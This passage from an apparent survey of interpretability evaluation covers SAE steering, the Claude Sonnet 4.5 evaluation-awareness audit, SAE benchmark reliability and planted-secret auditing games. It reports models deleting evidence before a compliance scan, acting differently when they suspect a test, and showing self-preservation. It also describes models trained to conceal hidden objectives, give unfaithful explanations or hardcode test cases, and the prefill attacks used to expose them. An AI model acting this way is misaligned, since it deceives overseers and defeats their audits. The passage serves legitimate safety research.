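This is a real improvement for SAEs, but the comparison with LoRA favors them. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen's topics seem to be easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. LoRA might have scored higher on them too. Keeping only the best 50 matches also limits the result to topics that have a good latent, while someone who wants to steer a model usually has a particular topic in mind.

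With the new labels, steering conveyed the concept nearly as well as prompting. Most of the remaining gap was therefore damage to fluency or to instruction following. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with latents "controlled damage" and see more use for it in research than in products. They also point out that prompting has an advantage because developers train models to follow prompts. This suggests looking for tasks where an instruction might not work, though it gives users no reason to prefer steering.

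### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

One practical task arose when a model began to notice that people were testing it. Before releasing a model, Anthropic puts it in invented situations where it could gain by misbehaving. In one, the model learns that a compliance scan is about to expose its misconduct and that it has a short time to delete the evidence without leaving a record. On a set of 100 such prompts, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved about 11% of the time, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, never did. But Sonnet 4.5 remarked in more than 80% of its answers that the situation looked like a test, so nobody could tell whether it would behave as well if it thought the situation was real.

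For the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic researchers collected 14 directions that might represent the model's awareness of being tested. Ten were SAE latents with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of short prompts, for example by subtracting the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario". The researchers then steered the model away from one direction at a time.

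All 14 directions made Sonnet 4.5 mention testing less often. Some also made it misbehave, usually in 1% to 5% of cases and at most in 8% or 9%. The highest figure comes from the most effective direction, so it isn't an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use. The results do show that a score of zero on this test was not reliable evidence that the model would behave well.

To check whether any strong disturbance would make the model behave badly, the researchers steered with ten randomly chosen SAE latents at the same strength as the other latents. Mentions of testing fell less, and the model never misbehaved.

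A more specific confound is harder to exclude. Suppose one of the 14 directions is really a mixture,

*v* = *a* + *g*

where *a* represents awareness of being tested and *g* represents a disposition to behave ethically. Subtracting *v* removes both. The model would then misbehave because the researchers had taken away some of its ethics, even if awareness of the test had never affected its behaviour. Random directions can't rule this out, because they are unlikely to contain much of *g*.

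Anthropic thinks a mixture is unlikely, since the pairs of prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour and the latents don't appear to represent ethics, but it accepts that this isn't proof. In another of its tests, a set of scenarios about financial crime, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing only 10% of the time and never misbehaved, and steering didn't change that. If the directions simply made the model less ethical, one might expect some misbehaviour there too.

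A better check would be to steer a model in situations it clearly treats as real, because any misbehaviour there could not come from losing awareness of a test. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a similar check. One of its models, Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, used words suggesting awareness of a test in only 0.8% of answers, and removing an awareness direction left its rate of self-preserving answers almost unchanged. Steering toward awareness raised the mentions to 5.2% and lowered the self-preservation rate from 56.7% to 39.9%. This is what one would expect if awareness improves behaviour and the model had little of it to begin with. However, the experiment used a different model and a different direction, so it can't settle what happened in Sonnet 4.5.

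Awareness of being tested may take several forms that affect behaviour differently. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) examined what Qwen3-32B wrote in its reasoning when it suspected a test. The model complied with the request 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the user was testing how well it followed instructions than when it thought the user was testing its boundaries. Inserting such thoughts into its reasoning mostly shifted its behaviour in the predicted direction, so they weren't just descriptions of a decision already made. Two interventions could therefore reduce mentions of testing by the same amount but affect the model's behaviour quite differently.

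By the standard of downstream-task evaluation, another gap in the Sonnet 4.5 audit is that its steering experiments compared the chosen directions with random ones, not with competing techniques, the most obvious of which is telling the model that the situation is real. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) made that comparison on a model whose output contains a marker sensitive to whether the model seems to be under evaluation. A sentence in the prompt saying that this was not an evaluation brought the marker close to zero, and none of the steering directions worked as well. But such a sentence may work better on a model organism than on a model like Sonnet 4.5.

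### Finding what nobody was looking for

Besides providing directions for steering, SAEs helped the audit find concepts worth measuring, such as "fake or suspicious content", without anyone having to choose them beforehand. Four of the ten latents came from comparing the model at different stages of training, which showed them becoming more active on the misbehaviour tests.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, defend SAEs mainly as a way to discover unknown concepts. They accept that SAEs may be a poor way to act on known concepts, which is what the probing and steering comparisons test. Someone who wants to detect harmful requests, for example, can collect some and train a probe. That isn't possible without knowing what to look for, but an SAE can still provide a long list of candidate concepts.

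The distinction fits the results well, although Peng and colleagues drew it after most of those results were known. Even the negative studies partly support it. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the SAE latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. Only their harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. They fixed the data, which presumably helped the linear probe that later beat the SAEs. They aren't sure they would have noticed the problem without the SAE.

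Kantamneni and colleagues also used latents to find flaws in two datasets. In a dataset of human and AI writing, a latent for punctuation led them to notice that the AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. In a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, predictions from another latent repeatedly differed from the labels and were often correct. A vote among three language models on 1,000 of the sentences differed from the label in a quarter of cases.

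The team later showed that an ordinary logistic regression could have exposed both problems. For the punctuation problem, they ran the classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text and saw that punctuation activated it most. So SAEs weren't necessary, but it's easier to design the right baseline once you know what it should find. Such a baseline still needs labelled data, which an auditor looking for an unknown problem doesn't have. SAEs have also helped people extract goals that other researchers had hidden in a model.

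None of this guarantees that the latents are the model's own concepts, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) questions whether SAEs do better than random baselines. Anthropic's interpretability team describes SAEs as a valuable auditing tool in *Circuits Updates* (2026). In the workflow it describes, researchers find a worrying transcript, look for important latents in it, and then use those latents to monitor other transcripts. But SAEs are awkward to use because even a short transcript can activate thousands of latents, many of them related to grammar or particular words.

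One remedy is to average the activations over a whole turn of the conversation and train the SAE on the averages. In one example, a chatbot wrongly answers 95 when asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9. An ordinary SAE mainly produced latents for digits and arithmetic, while the averaged version had a latent for wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the averaged latents as a description of the turn 77% of the time. However, they were worse at picking out the right turn from ten, with 74% accuracy compared with 95% for the ordinary SAE. These results don't show whether either SAE would help an auditor more than having a language model read the transcript.

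### Putting activations into words

Newer tools describe activations in ordinary English instead of listing latents. *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Training them requires questions with known answers, such as what instructions the other model was given.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to do without the answers. They make two copies of the model they want to study. The first turns an activation *h* into a written description *z*, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for making

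L = E‖*h* − R(*z*)‖²

as small as possible, where R(*z*) is the rebuilt activation. The researchers first train both copies on summaries written by another model, without which the descriptions come out as nonsense. The finished systems recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

The formula has the same weakness as the one for SAEs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a good reconstruction doesn't make the description true, because the score only compares two lists of numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions do contain false details. For instance, if a text mentions a royal dynasty, the description may name a king the text doesn't mention. Naming the wrong king from that dynasty could still help reconstruct the activation.

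The describing model may also fill gaps with its own knowledge. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses experiments in which descriptions seemed to come from the describing model's processing instead of the activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can also develop blind spots for particular concepts, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the activation lacks it.

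For these reasons, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes that recur over several tokens and then check them with other methods. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, an early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, and they mentioned Russian well before any appeared in the answer. This led the team to search the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers. Finding this faulty data would have been useful even if the descriptions had been wrong about the model's reasoning.

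They also tested the descriptions by editing them. Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", and the description at the end of the previous line mentioned a rabbit. The team rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. About half the time, the model switched to the new rhyme, ending the line with "mouse" or "house".

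The strongest practical result so far comes from a test in which automated auditors each investigated a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Auditors with natural language autoencoders found the root cause more often than those with the baseline tools, and some found it without seeing the data that had caused the problem. The correct answer was known in this test, unlike in the audits of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

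## Can a method score well without finding anything real?

Since nobody has a list of a real language model's features, researchers judge a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by scores, such as how accurately it reconstructs activations or how well its latents detect a concept. A high score can mislead for at least three reasons: the baseline was too weak, the score varies a lot by chance, or people have optimised for the score itself. Researchers check for these problems by building data whose features they know, and by running the usual tests on SAEs that should fail them.

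### Making features for an SAE to find

To make synthetic activations, researchers choose some directions to serve as the true features and add up a few of them at a time:

*a* = *c*₁*d*₁ + *c*₂*d*₂ + … + *c*ₙ*d*ₙ + *b*

Here *d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, *c*ᵢ is its strength in this activation, and *b* is a constant offset. Most strengths are zero. The SAE must recover the directions from the sums alone.

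Suppose the activations have three dimensions, and the true features "French", "question" and "insult" have one dimension each. An SAE with three latents learns the decoder directions A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 0.8, 0.6) and C = (0.96, 0, 0.28). Their cosine similarities with the true features are:

| Latent | French | Question | Insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
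| C | 0.96 | 0 | 0.28 |

One common score pairs each latent with a different feature, choosing the pairs that give the highest total. Here A goes with French, B with question and C with insult, and the average is (1.00 + 0.80 + 0.28)/3 = 0.69. A more lenient score takes the best latent for each feature and allows repeats. B can then count for both question and insult, which raises the average to (1.00 + 0.80 + 0.60)/3 = 0.80. French is the only feature the SAE has found cleanly, though either average might suggest that it has mostly succeeded.

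Latent B also shows how training can produce a wrong answer. Suppose every insult in the data is phrased as a question, giving activations such as (0, 4, 3). An SAE with the true directions needs two latents, with values 4 and 3, so its sparsity penalty is 7λ. Latent B alone can produce the same activation with a value of 5, so the penalty is 5λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the blend has the lower training loss.

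### Good reconstructions from the wrong features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. In their long-tailed setting, a few features are common and most are rare. They trained four types of SAE, with settings chosen to suit the data, and measured explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstructions *â* capture:

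R² = 1 − E‖*a* − *â*‖² / Var(*a*)

Three of the four types explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The exception was TopK, which recovered 43%. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest latents for each activation and sets the rest to zero.

Korznikov and colleagues expect real features to be even harder to recover, because real features don't occur independently of one another as their synthetic ones do. But their test may be harder than a real model in another way, because features are easier to confuse in fewer dimensions. Two random directions typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.1 in the test's 100 dimensions, compared with about 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations. A real model may also have far more features, however, and nobody knows how many.

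Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tried to make synthetic data more realistic in *SynthSAEBench*. Its standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features tend to occur together, and many belong to hierarchies. A feature like "golden retriever", for example, can occur only when "dog" does, and "dog" and "bird" can't occur together. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents because researchers generally assume that real models have more features than the SAEs trained on them have latents.

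None of the five types of SAE tested recovered the features perfectly. Each latent's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, measured how well it detected the feature it matched best. The best SAEs averaged about 0.88. Logistic regressions trained directly on the activations averaged 0.974, but unlike the SAEs, they had labelled examples of every feature.

Every feature here was a direction, and the SAEs still fell short. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore blame the SAEs and how people train them. It may also be true that language models don't represent features as directions, a common explanation for the poor results of SAEs on them.

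Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four types on this data. With 20 latents active, TopK had an average similarity of 0.64 on the more lenient score, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the others. They regard TopK's advantage as an artefact of simple synthetic data, since it did not appear in their tests on a real model. But the features in SynthSAEBench are correlated, so the advantage doesn't depend on features occurring independently.

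### How well can random parts do?

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues built baselines by preventing part of an SAE from learning. They tested three versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions stay random, and only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** random weights determine when each latent is active, and only the decoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but it has to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

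These baselines should do badly on any score that depends on finding real features. The best of them scored close to ordinary SAEs, with 0.87 versus 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 versus 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 versus 0.72 for editing.

In the interpretability test, one language model describes a latent from texts that activate it, and another uses the description to predict which other texts will activate it. Probing measures how accurately the best latent detects a concept. The editing test copies latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to see whether this makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing its other answers, such as which language Parisians speak.

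The table shows one type of SAE, BatchTopK, on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |

No single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. The frozen decoder did well at probing but not editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. Across three layers in two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing, so "match" is too strong a word for the overall result. The gaps are still small for a comparison between supposedly real features and partly random ones.

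Some of the ties on editing are uninformative because the trained SAEs did hardly better than an edit that changed nothing. On the other two layers, they scored only 0.51 to 0.53. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at leaving others alone, so an edit that did nothing would get about 0.5. One baseline on Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485.

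The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start *r* can have the form

*w* = 0.8*r* + 0.6*f*

where *f* is any direction of length one perpendicular to *r*. In thousands of dimensions, a random start is almost perpendicular to any given feature, so a latent can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with that feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent being able to match a given feature exactly is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but a partial match may be enough to pass a test.

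They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31 with a typical feature. Editing fell to 0.681 and single-latent probing to 0.637. Most of the editing score remained even though the decoder could learn very little. The encoder could still learn, though, and the editing test trains a mask to choose which latents to copy.

SAEs do much worse when neither the encoder nor the decoder has been trained. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) gave an SAE entirely random weights and adjusted it to match an ordinary SAE's average number of active latents. It did worse than the ordinary SAE on all six tests that Chanin examined from SAEBench, the standard suite for evaluating SAEs, including editing (0.29 compared with 0.70) and interpretability (0.69 compared with 0.79). The tests can therefore distinguish trained SAEs from untrained ones,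 which partly answers the objection raised by the frozen baselines, but this is a minimal requirement for a benchmark.

Chanin also took an ordinary SAE and shuffled its decoder, so that each latent added some other latent's direction. The editing score fell to 0.29, but the probing and interpretability scores stayed the same because they depend only on when latents are active. Neither of those two tests therefore gives direct evidence about whether an SAE's directions are right, and neither penalizes an SAE for having a frozen random decoder.

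A latent can also score well on interpretability because its description is accurate, even if that description reflects nothing the model has learned. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights and found the latents about as interpretable as those from trained models. The later version of the paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, limits the claim to "many settings". As with the random BERT network, a latent can track a word or group of words without the model having learned to use it.

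A better control can reveal differences that an easy test misses. *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of clinical-trial documents, had a language model name each feature and then checked whether the feature was active on text written to fit the name. This test did not distinguish SAE latents from neurons or random directions, because neurons and random directions are active on almost any text. When the text was written to fit a different feature's name, neurons and random directions still passed 36% to 66% of the time and SAE latents only 2% to 4%, so the latents were at least much more selective.

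The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) likewise says that descriptions should predict when a latent is inactive, including on texts that almost fit the description. It also identifies a confound in editing tests. When researchers edit a latent and insert the new reconstruction into the model, they also remove whatever the reconstruction misses. Some of the effect may come from that loss, so they also need to measure the effect of inserting the unedited reconstruction.

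### Differences too small to measure

Even with a good baseline, a small win may be luck. Chanin ran each SAEBench test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed, which affects choices such as which latents or examples the test uses. If *s* is the standard deviation of the five scores, then two SAEs tested once each need to differ by about

2.78 × √2 × *s* ≈ 3.93*s*

before the difference is significant at the usual 5% level.

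For single-latent probing, *s* was 0.009, so the threshold is 0.035. The gap between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder on the same model and layer was only 0.029. Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three runs, which helps, but the near-tie is partly because this score is too noisy to detect small differences. Probing with five latents is less noisy, with a threshold of 0.012, and there the trained SAE led by 0.052.

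Researchers usually compare SAEs that are much more alike than that. Chanin trained four versions of one SAE that differed in a single setting, using three random seeds for each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other scores, including single-latent probing, a different version scored best with each of the three seeds.

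Choosing the highest scorer on a noisy test can create the appearance of progress. If ten SAEs are equally good and *s* is 0.009, the highest score will be about 0.014 above the average by luck. A team that published only that SAE could report this gap as an improvement, which would disappear when someone else reran the test.

A newer version of the probing test reduces noise by replacing the original five datasets with the 113 that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled. Its standard deviation with one latent is 0.001, and Chanin found it the most reliable of the tests, though it still struggled to separate very similar SAEs.

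### Does a better SAE get a better score?

Repeating a test doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. Chanin checked three tests for this problem by making synthetic versions of them and training 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, covering five types at seven levels of sparsity.

The first is probing. The second, spurious correlation removal (SCR), turns SHIFT into a score. It deletes the latents most associated with an unwanted feature and measures how much of a probe's bias this removes. The third, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), deletes the latents that matter most to one probe and checks whether this degrades that probe more than probes for related concepts.

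Chanin compared each test's ranking of the SAEs with their ranking by one-to-one similarity to the true features. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Test | Latents used or deleted | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Probing for single features | 1 / 4 / 16 | 0.70 / 0.76 / 0.49 |
| SCR | 10 / 100 / 500 | 0.65 / −0.15 / −0.64 |
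| TPP | 10 / 100 / 500 | −0.03 / 0.46 / 0.60 |

Probing accuracy correlated reasonably well with true quality. The correlation was lower with 16 latents, partly because the test became too easy. Almost every SAE exceeded 99% accuracy, although the SAEs' similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. When the concept combined two or three features, such as "feature A or feature B", the correlation with 16 latents was 0.87.

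SCR did much worse. With 500 latents deleted, better SAEs tended to get lower scores. At the usual setting of 10, scores correlated fairly well with SAE quality, but Chanin also tested a perfect SAE, built from the true features and their exact strengths, and it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

One possible reason is that SCR can delete more latents than an SAE needs for the unwanted feature. A perfect SAE needs only one or two, so if the test deletes 10, at least eight of them represent something else, and some of those may be useful to the probe. An SAE that spreads the unwanted feature over many latents would lose less of what the probe needs. If this is right, SCR penalises SAEs for isolating a feature in a single latent, which is what they are meant to do.

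TPP correlates better with SAE quality with more deletions, but the improvement is suspicious. Chanin assumed that the SAEs, with room for only a quarter of the features, would learn the most common ones. Yet the correlation was even higher when the test used rarer features that the SAEs should not have learned (0.71 with 500 deletions, compared with 0.60 for the common ones). TPP scores therefore seem to depend on something other than how well an SAE isolates its features.

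SCR and TPP also behaved oddly on Gemma-2-2B. With 500 deletions, both scores fell as training went on, for all four SAEs that Chanin followed. The study *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has a similar example. For one SAE configuration, ten times as much training data took the SCR score from 0.229 to −0.084, while its interpretability score rose from 0.692 to 0.736. (For another configuration, going from 5 million to 25 million left SCR almost unchanged.)

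Chanin treats a score that falls during training as a sign of a bad test. This assumes that training brings an SAE closer to the true features, which the results of Korznikov and colleagues cast doubt on. The synthetic experiment is stronger evidence against SCR because it doesn't depend on that assumption. The true features are known, and SCR still ranks a perfect SAE below imperfect ones.

Synthetic data may differ from a real model in ways that matter, so the correlations may not carry over. When Chanin changed how often the synthetic features occurred or how much their strengths varied, SCR's correlation at the usual setting ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Each figure is imprecise because it comes from only five trained SAEs. Nobody knows which version is most like a language model, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that real networks may contain "unknown unknowns" that no synthetic version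 includes. The interpretability and editing tests could not be included in this check because they need real text or a real model.

The probing result is encouraging but provisional. In two of the altered versions, probing scores also tracked quality on features outside the SAE's supposed range, so a good score does not necessarily mean that the SAE has a latent for the concept.

### Optimising for the metric

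A score can stop being a fair guide when people or training procedures optimize for it. Matching Pursuit SAEs, for example, had the best reconstructions on SynthSAEBench but matched the true features poorly. These SAEs choose the latent that best fits the activation, subtract its contribution, and repeat with what remains. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions between 1,536 and 256. With fewer dimensions the features overlap more, and the other SAEs reconstructed the activations less well. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed them better by using accidental overlaps between features, even as their match to the true features got worse.

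Matryoshka SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations from the first few latents alone, then from successively larger groups. They showed the opposite pattern, reconstructing activations poorly but generally matching the true features best, so choosing between the two types by reconstruction would have favored the wrong one. On language models, the two types show the same contrast between reconstruction and SAEBench scores, which is some evidence that the synthetic data captures something real.

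Training an SAE twice can also reveal the problem. If training finds the model's own features, two runs should find roughly the same ones. Chanin cites work by Paulo and Belrose in which runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 30% of their features. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports a more extreme case from runs with limited computing power. Reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving, but the similarity between the decoders was within 1.5% of what random directions would give.

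Finding the flaw in Matching Pursuit took a second measure that its training had not targeted. Better baselines and more seeds would not have revealed it, because the method's reconstructions were consistently better. A benchmark with known features can provide such a measure, but only as long as people don't tune their SAEs to it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso offer SynthSAEBench partly as a target for new designs, so it could eventually become unreliable in the same way. They recommend confirming any promising design on language models.

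Research on saliency maps had raised this concern earlier. Researchers often compared the maps by deletion, a faithfulness score calculated by removing the pixels a map marks as important and measuring how far the classifier's confidence falls. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), Colin, Fel and colleagues asked whether maps that scored well were also useful to people.

They recruited 1,150 people online. Participants studied 15 images in three batches, along with the classifier's answers and, for most of them, a map for each image. After each batch they had to predict the classifier's answers on seven new images without maps. The usefulness of a method was roughly

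accuracy of people trained with its maps / accuracy of people trained without maps

so a score above 1 means that the maps helped. The design resembles downstream-task evaluation in that it includes a baseline with no explanation. A further control group saw maps that ignored the classifier and only marked eye-catching parts of the image. They did worse than people with no maps in two of the three experiments, so having something extra to look at did not explain the gains.

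The first classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. GradCAM was the most useful method for this classifier, with a score of 1.34, and plain gradient maps were among the least useful, at 1.06. The second classifier distinguished two families of plants by their leaves. Plain gradients tied for the most useful method at 1.13, just ahead of GradCAM at 1.10. The third experiment used foxes that a classifier often confused, and no method helped significantly.

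Faithfulness did not predict how useful the maps were very well. In the two experiments where maps helped, the least useful methods were among the best on the deletion score, a measure of faithfulness, and the overall relationship was weak and possibly negative. Colin and colleagues worried that focusing on faithfulness was making explanations less useful.

The study doesn't show that true explanations are less useful than false ones. Six methods and two informative experiments provide too little data to establish a negative relationship, and deletion is only a rough measure of faithfulness because its result depends on what replaces the missing pixels. The participants were also not experts, who might have found the same maps more useful.

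More faithful maps also seemed unlikely to solve the fox problem, because the parts the maps highlighted looked very similar in kit foxes and red foxes. Even if a map correctly shows that the classifier relies on the ears, people may still be unable to predict its answer because they don't know what about the ears it responds to.

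## Can tests with a planted secret satisfy both standards?

When Casper and colleagues planted trojans in an image classifier, they gave people a practical task whose answer they already knew. Since 2025, several groups have built similar tests for language models. They train a model to have a hidden goal, a secret or a decision rule, then ask investigators who don't know it to find it. Researchers call such a model a model organism. The task resembles an alignment audit, in which a developer checks a model for hidden or unwanted behaviour, except that the test's designers know the right answer.

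The answer key covers the model's behaviour but not its mechanism. Suppose researchers train a model to add chocolate to every recipe. They can confirm an auditor's report of the habit, but not a claim that a particular latent causes it, because they don't know how the model stores the habit after training. They could check such a claim in a Tracr network, because Tracr compiles a known program into the weights. In a planted-secret test, an auditor can therefore get full marks with a false account of the model's internals, or without looking at them.

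### The auditing game

The best-known test of this kind is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. They gave a model the hidden objective of scoring well with reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as giving higher ratings to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and conceal the objective when asked about it. The model also exploited other flaws that it had seen only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

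Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

One objection is that teams could find the flaws largely by reading the training data. The invented documents described the flaws openly, so anyone who found a few of them had most of the answer. An SAE might help a team decide what to search for, but a lucky keyword search could also turn up the documents. The four teams' results can't separate the effect of having the data from the effect of having the weights, because the only team without the weights also lacked the data. A team with the data but not the weights would have provided the missing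 baseline.

The objection is about what deserves the credit, since developers have their own training data and should search it. But that data probably won't include documents describing a real hidden goal.

### Secrets that slip out

A team of people can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, used small language models as auditors instead. They trained three kinds of model to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it:

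- The Taboo model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it.
- The User Gender model gives advice suited to a user of one gender, but denies knowing the user's gender.
- The Secret Side Constraint model obeys an instruction written in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of characters, and won't reveal what the instruction was.

The most effective techniques were black-box. In a prefill attack, the auditor writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. A related technique has the model write the user's next message, since it may have learned to keep secrets only when writing as the assistant. When the auditor demanded the secret directly, these attacks succeeded over 90% of the time on the gender and side-constraint models.

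The white-box techniques included SAEs and the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into the words the model would predict if it stopped there. Both helped the auditor on the same two models, but less than prefilling did. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to answer without using its secret, and its activations may then contain no sign of the secret.

The white-box techniques did better on ordinary prompts, where the model had to use what it knew. As a control, the team extracted the same information from the original model, before it learned any secret. This helped the auditor only on the side-constraint model, and only a little, because the original model could already decode some Base64. The useful signal therefore came mostly from the planted secret.

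Almost no method worked on Taboo when the auditor asked for the word directly. Prefilling worked better when the auditor asked for the word in another language, apparently because training had suppressed only the English word. The secret was hard to extract partly because of this detail of the training, which an auditor could get around without seeing the activations.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, asked whether results like these depend on how researchers plant the behaviour. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and cheating on programming problems by hardcoding the test cases. They planted each one in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, by training the model on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour or on documents that describe it.

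They also trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. One method used only examples of good concealment. The other, called KTO, also used examples of confession and taught the model to avoid them, and it worked better than the first. Combining the fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of concealing them gives 56 models.

The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one extra tool until it had written 25,000 tokens. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The team ran it 16 times for each model and tool.

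With chat alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. Adding tools for prefilling, writing the user's message and completing raw text made no difference when the auditor had to operate them itself. When a second language model generated a wide range of inputs for these tools, success rose to between 51.6% and 58.0%, the three best results in the study.

White-box tools helped on one of the four types of model, those trained on documents and with the weaker concealment training. There, the five white-box tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with KTO training, they made the auditor slightly worse on average. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type. Steering the model towards honesty reduced overall success to 22.3%, because the steered model often produced false confessions of misbehaviour, which the auditor then pursued.

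In some of the black-box successes, too, the auditor may be finding the material that researchers used to plant the secret. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour can reproduce similar documents when asked to continue a piece of text. Completing raw text with help from the second model reached 86.6% on the document-trained models with the weaker concealment. On models trained on demonstrations and with KTO, no tool of any kind beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

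Several of the behaviours, such as flattering everyone, are also visible in ordinary conversation. Marks, in *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects*, would leave such easily recognised problems to ordinary training, so they are poor tests of what interpretability could add.

The score depends on the auditor as well as the tool. On the model that hardcodes test cases, the SAE tool returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the answer, but the auditor kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap, in which a tool can produce good evidence without helping the auditor reach the right conclusion.

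The SAE tool did help with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, and it would look like a clear success if compared only with chat. On the version trained on documents with the weaker concealment, chat alone found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs and the SAE raised this to 8. But activation oracles found it in 14 and the assisted version of prefilling in 15.

Even the answer key is incomplete, because the team didn't remove bad behaviors Llama already had. An auditor can therefore find a real problem and get no credit for it.

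### Pando

In both studies, an auditor could often learn the secret by asking in the right way. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder. If a white-box tool helps an auditor find something that a better prompt would also have revealed, its success doesn't show that it provided information available only from inside the model. They designed a benchmark to control how much a model reveals about itself.

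Each of their 720 models answers yes or no to a described case. In one scenario, the question is whether to buy a car, given ten facts about it, such as brand, price and condition. A random decision tree determines the right answer. With a tree of depth 2, for example, the right answer might be to buy a new car if it costs under $55,000 and a used one if under $45,000. Only condition and price matter in this tree, so the model should ignore the other eight facts. The trees range from depth 1 to depth 4, and a tree's depth equals the number of facts that matter.

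The team trained Gemma-2-2B on 100,000 cases for each tree and kept models that gave the right answer more than 95% of the time. The models differ in what they learned to say about their decisions:

- **Faithful explanation:** the model names the facts it uses, as in "yes, because condition = New and price < 55,000".
- **No explanation:** the model learned only to answer yes or no.
- **Unfaithful explanation:** the model gives the right answer but confidently explains it with a different rule, which uses none of the same facts.

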